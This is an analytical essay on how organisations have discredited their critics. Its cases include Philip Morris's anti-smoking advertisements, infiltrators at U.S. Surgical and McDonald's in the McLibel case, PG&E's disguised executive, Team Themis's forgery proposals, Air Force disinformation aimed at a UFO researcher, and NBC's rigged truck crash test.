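In 1998, Philip Morris created a youth smoking prevention department and began a national advertising campaign with the slogan "Think. Don't Smoke". The company was now itself criticising teenage smoking, so it could choose which criticism to broadcast. When its staff discussed whether to claim support for American Lung Association programmes, they wanted to do so only if the programmes were not disguised attacks on the industry.

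In 2000, the American Legacy Foundation began a rival campaign, called "truth," that made those attacks. The states had set up the foundation with money from their settlement with the industry. The campaign's advertisements told teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived the public.

"Think. Don't Smoke" was weak criticism because it left out the most damaging things a critic could say about cigarettes, even though nobody can refute the advice not to smoke. Harris and colleagues' work on faint praise suggests how this omission could do harm. A teenager who sees an anti-smoking advertisement that gives no serious reason to avoid cigarettes may conclude that none exists. The teenager has less reason to conclude this after noticing that a cigarette company paid for the advertisement, because such a company would hardly make the best case against its own product.

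*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly et al., 2002) compared the two campaigns using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one conducted before "truth" began and another ten months into it. It used a statistical model to separate the effect of the advertisements from other influences. Teenagers who had seen "truth" advertisements were consistently more likely to hold anti-tobacco attitudes and beliefs. Those who had seen the Philip Morris advertisements generally were not, and they were more open to smoking.

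Surveys like these cannot show that the Philip Morris advertisements made anyone more open to smoking, because teenagers who were already curious about cigarettes may have paid more attention to the advertisements or remembered them better when interviewed. The American Legacy Foundation also had a stake in the comparison because it ran one of the two campaigns. It published a separate report by Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) on teenagers' reactions to both.

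A later evaluation, *Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company-Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006), used television ratings from 75 American media markets, rather than teenagers' memories, to estimate how many of the industry's advertisements an average teenager in each market would have seen. The researchers matched these estimates with school surveys of 103,172 students from 1999 to 2002. According to a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, they adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws and other anti-smoking advertising on television. Public health agencies and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for the research.

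The industry's advertisements aimed at teenagers had little relation to what students believed, intended or did. A second set encouraged parents to talk to their children about smoking. Wakefield and colleagues found that among students in grades 10 and 12, mostly aged 15 to 18, each additional viewing of one of these parent advertisements was associated with higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days (odds ratio 1.12, confidence interval 1.04 to 1.19). If 25 of every 100 students would have smoked anyway, an odds ratio of 1.12 raises that to about 27 (interval about 26 to 28). Students in these grades who saw more of the parent advertisements also thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more and were more likely to intend to smoke.

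The evidence that the youth advertisements did no good is stronger than the evidence that the parent advertisements did harm. The harm appeared only among older students. Wakefield and colleagues also knew how many advertisements people in an area had seen on average, but not which students had seen them, and areas where people saw more of them may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. Teenage smoking was falling quickly throughout this period. The share of American twelfth-graders who had smoked in the past month fell from more than a third in 1997 to just over a quarter in 2002. If the parent advertisements did increase smoking, other influences outweighed that effect.

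Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, said the company's aim was to delay smoking until the age of 18. She said this under questioning at a trial, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. Wakefield and colleagues treated the statement as an admission, because public health campaigns aim to prevent people from ever starting. It can also serve as a defence, because Philip Morris could legally sell cigarettes to adults but not to children, and it could sincerely want to stop children from smoking without wanting to put them off cigarettes for life. HealthDay went further, reporting that the company seemed to have intended the harmful results. That does not follow from Levy's testimony, since a company that wanted to delay smoking until 18 would have failed if more 16-year-olds smoked.

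Philip Morris may not have needed its advertisements against youth smoking to change any teenager's behaviour. McDaniel, Lown and Malone (2017), in *It doesn't seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*, found in the company's documents that concern about regulation drove its interest in preventing youth smoking. A company that runs such a campaign can tell legislators that it is already dealing with the problem. Surveys of teenagers cannot show whether legislators believed this.

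### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

Bans on smoking in offices and restaurants were a more direct threat to cigarette sales, and the case for them depended on evidence that second-hand smoke harms other people. Philip Morris wanted to discredit that evidence without appearing to be involved. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, two researchers at UCSF, found that Philip Morris worked through lawyers and public relations firms to recruit other industries to a movement for "sound science", which hid the company's role (UCSF, 2001). It also hired firms to help set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers.

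Steven Milloy, later the coalition's executive director, had worked for a lobbying firm that Philip Morris called its "primary contact" on second-hand smoke. The coalition was astroturfing, since it concealed who had started it and why, but its work beyond tobacco brings it closer to amplifying weak criticism. The coalition also attacked claims about global warming and damage to the ozone layer, according to *Junk Science (Doc Index)*, a page on SourceWatch, a wiki run by critics of corporate public relations. It called research that hurt industry "junk science" and research that cleared industry "sound science".

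Grouping different warnings under one label can help an industry even if most of the warnings are true. If an official hears about second-hand smoke as one of ten alarms, and two turn out to be false, she may decide that the scientists who raise such alarms would raise them regardless of the evidence, and trust them less about the other eight. An industry spokesman can also choose which alarm to discuss on television, and he will naturally choose one of the two false ones.

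It is less clear that Philip Morris intended this. UCSF says the company wanted to hide its involvement, and SourceWatch says it wanted to bring chemical and energy companies into the coalition. Either aim would be a good reason to cover many subjects, even if none of the warnings were weak. Global warming and the ozone layer would also have been poor choices for making the evidence on smoking look bad by association. In 1987, years before the coalition existed, governments found the evidence on ozone strong enough to sign a treaty against the chemicals responsible. Company papers showing that planners had searched for already discredited health scares to list beside second-hand smoke would be strong evidence of the tactic. The campaign that UCSF and SourceWatch describe looks more like an attempt to manufacture doubt about several subjects at once.

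In Europe, where governments had not yet restricted second-hand smoke, Philip Morris promoted Good Epidemiology Practices, a set of research standards that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first proposed. Standards that sound neutral can exclude findings if they are strict enough. Living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, so a rule that ignored any increase smaller than a doubling would dismiss that finding. It would also dismiss many findings about low levels of pollution, and a chemical company could therefore want strict standards for its own reasons.

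None of this prevented the restrictions. California banned smoking in most indoor workplaces from 1995 and in bars from 1998. Ireland banned it in pubs and other workplaces in 2004, and many European countries followed. The industry's campaigns might still have delayed or softened some of these laws, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) recounts that legal settlements in the late 1990s closed three industry-funded bodies, including the Tobacco Institute. A federal court later found that the industry had conspired to deceive the American public and banned the companies from recreating such bodies.

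The industry's clearest successes against the evidence on second-hand smoke came from attacks on procedure. In Australia, its lobbying body went to court over how a government council had reviewed passive smoking. Freeman and Winstanley report that this kept the council from publishing its recommendations in 1997, although the case had identified no problem with the science. The industry then cited the outcome in the media as a reason to dismiss the whole report. Sunrise's planners had wanted an apparent failure by the industry's critics to publicize, and the case provided one without the industry having to find an extremist.

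Philip Morris had less success against the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. In 1997, Mongoven's firm advised the company that stopping the treaty was unrealistic and it should instead try to shape the text, for example by drawing attention to youth smoking. The final treaty covered much more than youth smoking. In 2003, 168 countries signed it, and it had 181 parties by January 2019, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* (2019).

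By the time of the treaty negotiations, many campaigners had read the industry's documents. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* reports that they were shocked and felt betrayed, and that most of them refused any contact with the companies. Philip Morris now had far fewer moderates to befriend and many more opponents who fitted its description of an extremist, but the public could also read the documents that had made those opponents so hostile.

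## U.S. Surgical and McDonald's: infiltrators inside protest groups

An infiltrator can watch a group of critics or change what it does. Suppose the battery company sends an employee to the engineer's campaign meetings under a false name. If he only takes notes, this is surveillance, which is dishonest but changes the campaign little. If he persuades two volunteers to set fire to a delivery van, he is a provocateur, an infiltrator who encourages a group or person to do something discrediting. Planting false documents works similarly, by getting critics to say something false.

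Many infiltrators do something in between, because a newcomer who attends every meeting and never helps will make people suspicious. The employee might stuff envelopes with leaflets, some of which make weak claims. Whether this is provocation depends on whether the volunteers would have sent the leaflets without his help and whether his employer wanted them sent.

### Fran Trutt and the bomb at U.S. Surgical

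U.S. Surgical, a Connecticut company that made surgical staples, demonstrated them on anaesthetised dogs, and critics objected. In November 1988, police arrested the animal-rights activist Fran Trutt as she was placing a pipe bomb in the company's car park.

Trutt had help from two people who worked for Perceptions International, a security firm hired by U.S. Surgical. Animal People's *Michelson won case against U.S. Surgical*, a later account in an animal-protection newspaper, names them as Mary Lou Sapone and Marcus Mead. Sapone befriended Trutt, lent her the money for four pipe bombs and introduced her to Mead, who drove her to the car park with one of the bombs. Trutt spent a year in custody. The same newspaper's earlier report, *Insurer settles in FoA vs. U.S. Surgical* (1997), describes the money as a gift and seems to say it came from Mead.

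In both versions, the contractor's people paid for the bomb and took Trutt to the place where she meant to leave it. It is less clear what she would have done without them. She may already have been determined to attack the company, and her arrest at the scene is consistent with a sting, in which investigators let a plan go ahead so they can catch the person carrying it out. But investigators running a sting usually test whether someone will use an opportunity, and Trutt's new friends supplied nearly everything she needed for the attack.

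The evidence about U.S. Surgical itself is weaker. SourceWatch's *Perceptions International* quotes a report that the company and at least one representative of the security firm attended a meeting about Trutt. If they met before the arrest, U.S. Surgical knew about her in advance, but it might not have known that its contractor's staff were financing her. In July 1989, the security firm's president told the *Boston Globe* that the firm looked at "the animal-rights movement in general", including trends in philosophy and tactics that interested its clients. That describes surveillance, but a security firm would be unlikely to tell a newspaper about any provocation.

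Perceptions International may also have had its own motive, since catching a bomber would show its client that the danger was real and the fee worth paying. This is only an inference from who stood to benefit, but so is the theory that U.S. Surgical wanted a bomb in its own car park to make its critics look like terrorists.

Animal People reports that U.S. Surgical publicized the arrest to discredit animal-rights activists, and that Sapone's part in the case came out within days. The company might have publicized a genuine attack in the same way, so the publicity does not show that it had arranged this one. Sapone's quick exposure suggests why provocation is riskier than boosting a critic who is already foolish, since Trutt could say who had lent her the money and who had driven the car.

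The lawsuits that followed did not settle what happened. Friends of Animals, an animal-rights group, sued over the alleged wiretapping of its office and the use of Trutt to stage what its lawyer called a "so-called 'assassination' attempt" on Leon Hirsch, U.S. Surgical's president. A court dismissed these claims in 1993. U.S. Surgical had been suing the group since 1990, and a federal judge dismissed that suit in January 1997. Animal People reported in March that an insurer had settled, and quoted the group's lawyer as saying that the group would now appeal the 1993 decision. The accounts of Sapone and Mead support a charge of provocation against the contractor's people, but they do not prove that U.S. Surgical ordered it.

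### McDonald's and its private investigators

In 1986, London Greenpeace, a small group unconnected to Greenpeace International, produced a six-page leaflet called "What's wrong with McDonald's?" It accused the company of causing hunger in poor countries, destroying rainforest, selling unhealthy food, exploiting children through advertising, torturing animals and paying low wages. Words like "McCancer" and "McMurder" ran across the top of the pages.

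McDonald's began by objecting to the weakest claims. In October 1987, its solicitors wrote to Veggies, a Nottingham organisation that had reprinted the leaflet, and demanded an apology for the claim about rainforest. The magazine *Peace News* pointed out that they had not asked for a retraction of anything else. The solicitors then also objected to the words "torture" and "murder", but still not to the criticism of food or working conditions. Veggies apologised in 1988, admitting that it could find no specific evidence about the rainforest, and kept most of the leaflet in print. McDonald's had chosen which claims to contest, though a company is entitled to ask for the correction of a false charge.

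Stopping London Greenpeace was more difficult, because the group had no legal existence and nobody could sue it. Sidney Nicholson, a McDonald's vice-president, testified that a barrister told him in 1989 he would have to identify the individuals involved. In McSpotlight's *Day 259* (1996), a transcript from the later trial, he says the only way to do this was to put private investigators into the group. The company hired seven of them from two firms, and from October 1989 they attended more than forty meetings, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005). The meetings were open to the public but often drew fewer than ten people, as The Independent's *McDonald's 'used police sources' in libel case* reported. Investigators therefore made up a substantial share of the people at some meetings.

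Some of the investigators helped distribute the leaflet. One volunteered to spend a day answering the group's letters, and some of the letter writers received a copy. Another put anti-McDonald's leaflets into envelopes several times, and a third helped run a stall where people picked up the leaflet. A fourth handed out a shorter version outside the company's head office, where someone filmed her.

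In September 1990, McDonald's sued five members of the group for libel. Three apologised, and the company dropped its claims against them. The other two, Helen Steel and David Morris, fought the case, which newspapers called "McLibel". They argued that McDonald's had consented to the leaflet because its own agents had helped circulate it. Steel said that by January 1990 so few people were attending that the group was discussing whether it had a future. She said the investigators had kept the numbers up.

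The judge rejected this argument. Bell (1997), in *Justice Bell's Verdict*, explained that the law distinguishes between enquiries meant to trace a libel to its source and enquiries meant to lead someone into a libel he would not otherwise have committed. A company that makes the second kind of enquiry cannot complain of the result. Bell accepted Nicholson's evidence that he had told the two firms their agents must not act as "agents provocateurs", and found that the agents had helped with the leaflet to remain convincing as members. He thought the group had needed no encouragement, and he called the idea that McDonald's had consented to the leaflet "bizarre". McDonald's did not sue over any copies its own agents had sent out.

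Bell relied heavily on people whom McDonald's employed or had hired, and the company had not been open about their work. It first told the defendants that the investigators had made no notes. When the notes came to light during the trial, McDonald's opposed their release, and the judge ordered it to hand over only the parts relevant to the investigators' evidence. Even so, surveillance explains the facts better than provocation. The leaflet was three years old when the investigators arrived, and the company gave up its claims against anyone who would apologise for it. If McDonald's had wanted London Greenpeace to keep embarrassing itself, it would have had no reason to silence the group.

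Steel may still have been right about the attendance. Seven extra people can revive a group that usually has fewer than ten, whatever their reasons for coming. If so, McDonald's accidentally amplified the leaflet while trying to suppress it.

### Bob Lambert and the writing of the leaflet

Police also infiltrated London Greenpeace. Bob Lambert spent five years in the group as "Bob Robinson" while working for the Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police that spied on political activists. In 2013, the Irish Times' *Co-author of 'McLibel' leaflet claimed to have been a policeman* reported that a book by *Guardian* journalists Paul Lewis and Rob Evans named Lambert as one of the leaflet's authors. By then, Scotland Yard had been investigating his role for several months.

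The Undercover Policing Inquiry, a judge-led public inquiry, heard evidence about Lambert's work in late 2024. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI* (2024), a report on the hearings by a group that campaigns for the people the police spied on, treats it as established that he co-wrote the leaflet. The group has also published a photograph of him handing it out in Oxford Street in 1986, but this doesn't prove that he helped write it. Lambert gave evidence for nearly seven days and, according to the Public Interest Law Centre's *Bob Lambert a wake up call*, found the details "hard to recall".

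None of this came out at the libel trial. Paul Gravett, a member of the group, testified that he had not known the people who produced the leaflet and that they had left soon afterwards. Bell found him unreliable on this point. Bell concluded that Morris had helped to produce the leaflet, though he could not say how, and held Morris responsible for the copies that circulated later. If Lambert helped to write it, the same reasoning could have made a police officer liable for the libel. Steel, whom McDonald's sued, did not join the campaign until 1988.

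Helping to write a leaflet does not show that Lambert wanted it to be bad. He may have been making himself useful to the group, as an investigator might by stuffing envelopes. Proving sabotage would require something like a report to his managers saying that he had added claims he knew to be false. One of the leaflet's worst claims, that McDonald's was destroying Amazonian rainforest, had already appeared in a London Greenpeace leaflet from about the end of 1984.

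Lambert was also working for the police, not for McDonald's, although the police did help the company with its case. Nicholson testified that Special Branch, the police department that dealt with political activity, had supplied information about the campaigners. Statewatch's *UK* recounts that officers had identified protesters outside the company's headquarters, and two of them later received writs. But this help does not show that McDonald's knew, in 1986 or later, that an officer had worked on the leaflet.

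Later evidence to the Inquiry concerns spying on the defence. John Dines, another undercover officer, became the group's treasurer and deceived Steel into a long relationship, which Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance says gave him access to her plans for the trial. Steel described the relationship to the Inquiry in June 2026, as Foot (2026) reported in *Spycops*. According to the Morning Star, an undercover officer has also admitted passing his managers the free legal advice that Keir Starmer, then a barrister and later prime minister, gave to Steel and Morris. This surveillance was a grave intrusion and could have helped McDonald's win in court if the information reached the company, but it would not have made the company's critics look foolish.

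In July 2026, the Home Office began consulting on whether the Inquiry's next phase should go ahead, as Foot (2026) reported in *Campaigners fear 'spy cops' inquiry may be shut down*. That phase concerns policing more recent than the 1980s.

### What the court decided and what it cost McDonald's

The trial lasted 313 court days, longer than any other in English history. Steel worked part-time in a bar for about £65 a week, and Morris was an unemployed single father. They could not get legal aid, so for most of the trial they represented themselves against a team of experienced libel lawyers.

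English law presumed that a damaging statement was false until the person who published it proved otherwise. A finding of "not proved" therefore means only that Steel and Morris failed to establish the claim. Bell's *Summary of the Judgment* (1997) and the longer judgment reached these conclusions:

| Claim in the leaflet | Finding in 1997 |
|---|---|
| McDonald's causes starvation in poor countries and evicts small farmers | Untrue |
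| It destroys rainforest and forces out the people who live there | Untrue |
| It lies about using recycled paper | Untrue |
| It knowingly sells food that carries a serious risk of cancer or heart disease | Untrue, but its advertising claimed nutritional benefits that the food did not match |
| It knowingly exposes customers to a serious risk of food poisoning | Untrue |
| It exploits children through its advertising | True |
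| It is responsible for cruelty to animals | True of some of the animals used for its food |
| It pays low wages | True in Britain, not proved in the United States |
| It provides bad working conditions and exploits women and black people | Not proved |
| It gets rid of workers who support unions | Untrue |

The judge awarded McDonald's £60,000 in damages against Morris, with Steel jointly liable for £55,000 of it. In 1999, the Court of Appeal accepted that people who ate enough McDonald's food ran a very real risk of heart disease, though not of cancer. It also treated the allegations about pay and conditions as comment and reduced the damages to £40,000 for Morris and £36,000 for Steel. As of 2005, McDonald's had not tried to collect the money.

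In 2005, Steel and Morris won a case against the British government at the European Court of Human Rights. The court ruled that the lack of legal aid had denied them a fair trial. It also ruled that the unequal proceedings and the size of the damages relative to their incomes had violated their freedom of expression. It awarded them a total of €35,000, plus costs. But it did not object in principle to a large company suing its critics, or to a law that made the critics prove their claims.

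McDonald's sued over almost the whole leaflet, abandoning the narrow approach it had taken with Veggies. A case about rainforest and starvation alone would have been much easier to win. The broader suit let the two defendants call witnesses on animal welfare, advertising and pay, and a High Court judge agreed with them on parts of all three. His findings were far harder to dismiss than a leaflet that said "McMurder". Bell noted that the defendants' fight had brought even their false allegations to a national audience, whereas the leaflet's original distribution had been several thousand copies.

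McDonald's spent £10 million on the case, according to the Mail & Guardian, and some of the press portrayed it as a bully. A spokesman told The Independent that the company had sued to prove the allegations untrue and had succeeded. The damage to its reputation is hard to measure. McDonald's had about 380 restaurants in Britain when the lawsuit began and 674 by May 1996, so the publicity had not stopped it from growing. It might have grown faster without the trial, but nobody has shown that.

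There is some proof that McDonald's intended to discredit Steel and Morris, though it concerns the company's publicity and not its infiltrators. Before the trial, McDonald's gave journalists and customers documents accusing the two of publishing a leaflet they knew to be false. Bell found that Steel had believed the leaflet and that McDonald's had not justified the accusation against Morris either. He also found that McDonald's had acted partly to discredit them. Steel and Morris still lost their counterclaim, because the law gave McDonald's some freedom in replying to a public attack and Bell thought replying was its main purpose.

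### PG&E and "Ralph"

In 2010, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, was installing wireless electricity meters, and some customers feared that the radio waves would harm their health. William Devereaux, the senior director who had been running the programme, joined their online discussions as "Ralph Florea". According to a report by the state regulator's staff, *Investigation Report of Pacific Gas & Electric Company's Violation* (Poschl, 2012), Devereaux asked to join another private group that November, but his email displayed his real name next to the false address. The moderator, Sandi Maurer, asked if he was the head of the programme and said the group would love his help in getting a moratorium on the meters. He did not reply, and he resigned within a week.

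Devereaux said he had been trying to understand customers' views, according to CBS News' *PG&E Executive Snoops On SmartMeter Critics* (2010). Maurer's organisation was also opposing PG&E in a case before the regulator, so its private discussions could have been useful to the company's lawyers. Devereaux told a newspaper that he had acted without informing other executives, according to CalCoastNews' *PG&E executive caught spying on critics* (2010). But Poschl found that Devereaux had forwarded six emails from the groups to colleagues, including his boss and a director in the legal department, and concluded that senior managers knew of the deceit.

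Besides watching, "Ralph" told one campaigner's readers that decades of research had found no biological harm from radio waves. After a protest, he taunted the campaigner with "Good luck pulling that off the next time", and in an email to another group he accused the same man of hypocrisy. Poschl concluded from such messages that Devereaux had infiltrated the groups to "discredit and/or influence" opponents of the meters.

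This is plainly right in one sense, since calling an opponent a hypocrite is an attempt to discredit him. But a provocateur would have encouraged the groups to make wilder claims about brain cancer or to damage the meters. Devereaux used his false name to argue that their fears were mistaken. That is closer to astroturfing, because readers took a senior employee for an ordinary member of the public. If the groups had believed him, they would have become more moderate and harder to ridicule.

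PG&E agreed in 2013 to pay $390,000 and improve its training and social media rules, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Fines PG&E in Investigation of Employee Misconduct* (2013). Utility Dive reported that opponents of the meters saw Devereaux's conduct as a way to mislead activist groups. The messages Poschl quoted support the charge of deception, but none encouraged anyone to do something foolish.

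## False evidence: planted documents and critics' own mistakes

A forger can send critics a false document without meeting them, while an infiltrator has to attend meetings for months with people who can later testify about him. If the battery engineer receives a forged test report and publishes it, the company can refute it without mentioning her real tests.

Three American contractors offered to do something like this in 2010, but their plan apparently never got beyond a sales pitch. The closest operation anyone carried out was the US Air Force's. Critics also produce false evidence on their own, as NBC did in 1992 when it broadcast a rigged crash test.

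### Team Themis

In October 2010, the law firm Hunton & Williams approached Palantir, a data-analysis company, about investigating a client's opponents. The client turned out to be the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby. Palantir brought in two other security contractors, Berico Technologies and HBGary Federal, and the three called themselves Team Themis. The group asked for $200,000 for the first month and $2 million for the following six.

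One of their sample reports contained a plan to forge a document, pass it to US Chamber Watch, a union-backed group that opposed the Chamber, and then expose the forgery, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2011). The plan suggested "perhaps highlighting periodical financial information" in the document. The report also proposed two "fake insider personas" to help discredit the Chamber's opponents.

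In December, a partner at the law firm Hunton & Williams asked the team from Palantir Technologies, HBGary Federal, and Berico Technologies for a few slides on WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents. The slides were for "a large US Bank". The firm also represented Bank of America, and according to rumour WikiLeaks was about to publish that bank's internal emails. The team delivered its presentation, *The WikiLeaks Threat*, the next morning. Its slide of possible tactics includes the line "Submit fake documents and then call out the error." WikiLeaks was an obvious target for this because it published documents more than arguments, and one proven forgery would give readers a reason to doubt all the others.

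The same slide proposed a media campaign portraying WikiLeaks as radical and reckless. The contractors expected it to create "concern and doubt amongst moderates" but to have no effect on "the fanatics". The planners of Project Sunrise wanted something similar for the anti-smoking movement, and Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model includes a similar doubt about a campaign group's motives.

These plans became public after Aaron Barr, the head of HBGary Federal, boasted to a newspaper early in 2011 that he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a hacker collective that supported WikiLeaks. Anonymous then broke into his company's computers and published tens of thousands of its emails. Lipton and Savage (2011) reported in *Hackers Reveal Offers to Spy on Corporate Rivals* that HBGary had suggested some of the files might be "falsified". But Palantir and Berico confirmed that their own employees'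 emails were genuine.

The law firm asked for the proposals and received them, but it is less clear what the Chamber knew. The Chamber said that it had not requested, seen or discussed the plan, and that nobody had paid the contractors on its behalf. *Hacked e-mails reveal plans for dirty-tricks campaign against U.S. Chamber foes* (Eggen, 2011) quoted emails that seem to contradict part of this. In one, Barr suggested that his company had spoken "directly" to the Chamber. Another mentioned a demonstration that had "sold the Chamber in the first place".

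The salesmen who wrote those emails wanted a contract and may have been repeating what they hoped was true. A later email fits the Chamber's denial better. On 3 February 2011, a Berico employee reported that the law firm would pay nothing until the team had helped it win the Chamber's "buy-in", with a demonstration planned for 14 February (Johnson, 2011, *ChamberLeaks Timeline*). The chronology comes from ThinkProgress, a liberal website that was one of the team's targets. The Chamber may well have known that its lawyers were having its critics investigated, but the emails do not show that it knew about the forgery. Bank of America also said it had known nothing.

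Nobody seems to have rejected the forgery until it became public. Johnson records that the law firm complained about the price, but he mentions no objection to the tactics. After the plans became public, Palantir and Berico broke off relations with HBGary Federal and blamed it for them. Palantir put a 26-year-old engineer on leave. Berico's chief executive said that two junior analysts had known about the tactics and not told their superiors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce’s critics* (2011). But a Berico analyst had emailed the false-document plan to the lawyers. HBGary Federal and Hunton & Williams declined to comment.

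The leaked documents show that three contractors were willing to sell plans to plant false evidence, and that a major law firm kept talking to them after receiving the idea in writing. The Los Angeles Times found no evidence that the contractors carried out the plans, so it would be wrong to cite Team Themis as a case of planting.

### Paul Bennewitz and the Air Force

Paul Bennewitz was a physicist with his own business in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and his house overlooked a nuclear weapons storage site beside Kirtland Air Force Base. In 1979, he began recording low-frequency radio signals and filming strange lights over the area. He thought aliens were using the signals to control people they had abducted, but he may have been picking up a classified military project. He took his findings to the Air Force.

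The fullest first-hand account of what followed comes from William Moore, a UFO writer who had secretly informed on Bennewitz to Richard Doty, an agent of the Air Force Office of Special Investigations at Kirtland. In *UFOs and the U.S. Government*, a speech to a UFO conference in Las Vegas, Moore (1989) said that several government agencies had fed Bennewitz as much false material as he could absorb.

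By mid-1982, Bennewitz believed that aliens had made and then broken a secret treaty with the US government, and that they had a base under a mountain near the town of Dulce. He wrote or telephoned hundreds of times to journalists, members of Congress, military commanders and the president. He kept guns and knives all over his house, and told Moore that aliens came through the walls at night to inject him with chemicals. He eventually went into hospital for psychiatric treatment.

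The contractors planned to give WikiLeaks forged documents and then expose the forgery. The Air Force didn't need to expose its false story, because hardly anyone outside the UFO movement would believe it. Bennewitz really had recorded signals near a weapons store, which might have interested a journalist or a Soviet spy. But anyone who heard about the signals from him also heard about the supposed alien treaty and base, which gave them reason to doubt him.

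Bennewitz was a weak critic before the Air Force took an interest in him. He already believed in alien implants, and the head of a UFO group that Moore belonged to thought Bennewitz made great leaps of logic from incomplete data. The false material confirmed and expanded his beliefs, though nobody can say how far he would have gone without it.

The two main witnesses both took part in the operation, but they disagree about its purpose. Moore said it was meant to discredit Bennewitz and so protect whatever was behind the signals, after attempts to keep him quiet had failed. In the film *Mirage Men*, reviewed by Skeptoid (2014), Doty said the purpose was to find out whether Bennewitz had come across classified work and to distract him from it with stories about aliens.

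Doty also gave the journalist George Knapp a written statement with a third explanation, according to Coast to Coast AM (2012), a radio programme about the paranormal. He wrote that the Air Force had been interested in Bennewitz's links with a Russian scientist. Bennewitz was already convinced that the signals were alien, he said, "and we just let Paul believe that". On this account the Air Force planted nothing, but Doty has said elsewhere that his job included hoaxing documents and giving UFO researchers false information, as HuffPost reported. The Air Force would not say whether he was acting on orders.

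Two participants have admitted that government agents deceived UFO researchers, and both say Bennewitz was a target. Moore is the main source for the claim that the agents meant to make Bennewitz look mad. He sold books about UFOs and gave the speech to defend himself against other researchers' suspicions.

In Moore's account, few people checked what Bennewitz told them. One evening in 1982, Bennewitz pointed out some distant lights and said they were alien craft abducting people. Moore drove to the place and found helicopters with searchlights overhead. The next day he telephoned the base, which confirmed a search-and-rescue exercise. Two years later, Bennewitz was still showing the lights to visitors, and as far as Moore knew, nobody else had checked. Bennewitz also had a computer program that translated the signals into English. Many people read the messages, but very few examined the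 program, which assigned whole words and sentences to single pulses and so could have produced alien messages from ordinary Morse code.

The Air Force could not retract the stories once they had spread. Moore says that in 1983 Doty and others showed another researcher papers about a UFO crash at Aztec, New Mexico, to keep Bennewitz's signals out of a film. Moore later published evidence that two swindlers had invented the crash, but the researcher kept repeating the story for years. *Project Beta*, Lobster's review of a book about the case, attributes much of later UFO belief, and several themes of the television series *The X-Files*, to material that first passed through Bennewitz.

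More recent evidence makes operations of this kind easier to believe. In 2022, the Pentagon set up an office to investigate reports of UFOs and claims that the government was hiding alien technology. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025), a retired Air Force colonel confessed to the office's investigators in 2023 that he had planted doctored photographs of flying saucers in the 1980s. He had given them to the owner of a bar near Area 51, a secret test site in Nevada. The Air Force was developing stealth fighters there and wanted local people who glimpsed one to think it was alien.

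The investigators also found that for decades, some new commanders of secret programmes had received a fake briefing about "Yankee Blue", a project to copy an alien craft. The briefing deceived hundreds of people, many of whom never learned that it was false. Some later repeated the story to the Pentagon's investigators, evidently afraid of punishment.

The Pentagon has confirmed only part of this. A spokeswoman acknowledged that investigators had found fake programme materials about extraterrestrials, which the Pentagon had left out of its public report in 2024. The account of the photographs comes from the colonel's confession, as the Wall Street Journal reported it. When the article appeared, investigators did not know whether local officers had acted on their own or as part of a central programme. The article does not mention Bennewitz, so it supports Moore's story only by showing that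 other Air Force officers did similar things.

### The crash test on Dateline

On 17 November 1992, the NBC news programme *Dateline* broadcast a 15-minute report on General Motors (GM) pickup trucks. On models built from 1973 to 1987, the fuel tanks were outside the steel frame, where critics said a side collision could rupture them. About a minute of the report showed a car hitting a parked pickup, which caught fire. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had fixed toy rocket engines under the truck to light any fuel that leaked.

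GM asked to inspect the trucks, and NBC refused, saying they had gone for scrap. In January 1993, an Indiana journalist told the company that the test might have been deceptive. GM's investigators searched local junkyards until they found the trucks, interviewed firefighters who had been at the test, and used a court order to have the fuel tanks X-rayed. On 8 February, GM's general counsel, Harry Pearce, presented the results at a two-hour press conference and announced that the company was suing NBC for defamation.

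Pearce said X-rays showed no holes in the fuel tank, although NBC had reported that it was punctured. He said fuel had escaped because the testers had filled the tank to the top and used a cap that did not fit. The car had been travelling at 39 miles an hour, not 30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Charges NBC Rigged Test Crash* (1993). People connected with the test disputed some of this, saying that the cap fitted, that a broken headlamp had lit the fuel, and that testers often used igniters.

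NBC called its report "fair and accurate" on the day of the press conference. The next evening, its presenters apologised on air, and the network agreed to pay for GM's investigation. Two outside lawyers later reviewed the $4,200 test for NBC and found serious lapses of judgement but no intention to mislead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Finds Rigged Crash Violated Rules* (1993). Three producers resigned. GM had accused lawyers who were suing it of orchestrating the attack on its trucks, but there was no sign that anyone had planted the mistake.

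### What the bad test cost the safety case

The rigged test did not show whether the trucks were safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, had opened an investigation in December 1992 at the request of two consumer groups. On 9 April 1993, two months after NBC's apology, the agency asked GM to recall the trucks, but GM refused.

The regulator had its own evidence. NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation; Public Proceeding Scheduled* (1994) compared deaths in side-impact crashes where a fire broke out. Per truck on the road, GM's pickups had 2.8 times as many of these deaths as Ford's and 2.5 times as many as Dodge's. In some of the agency's crash tests, GM's tanks leaked and Ford's did not, at speeds that test-dummy readings suggested people could survive. The rate of deaths caused by fire had also fallen steeply after GM moved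 the tanks inside the frame for 1988, which is hard to explain by who bought the trucks.

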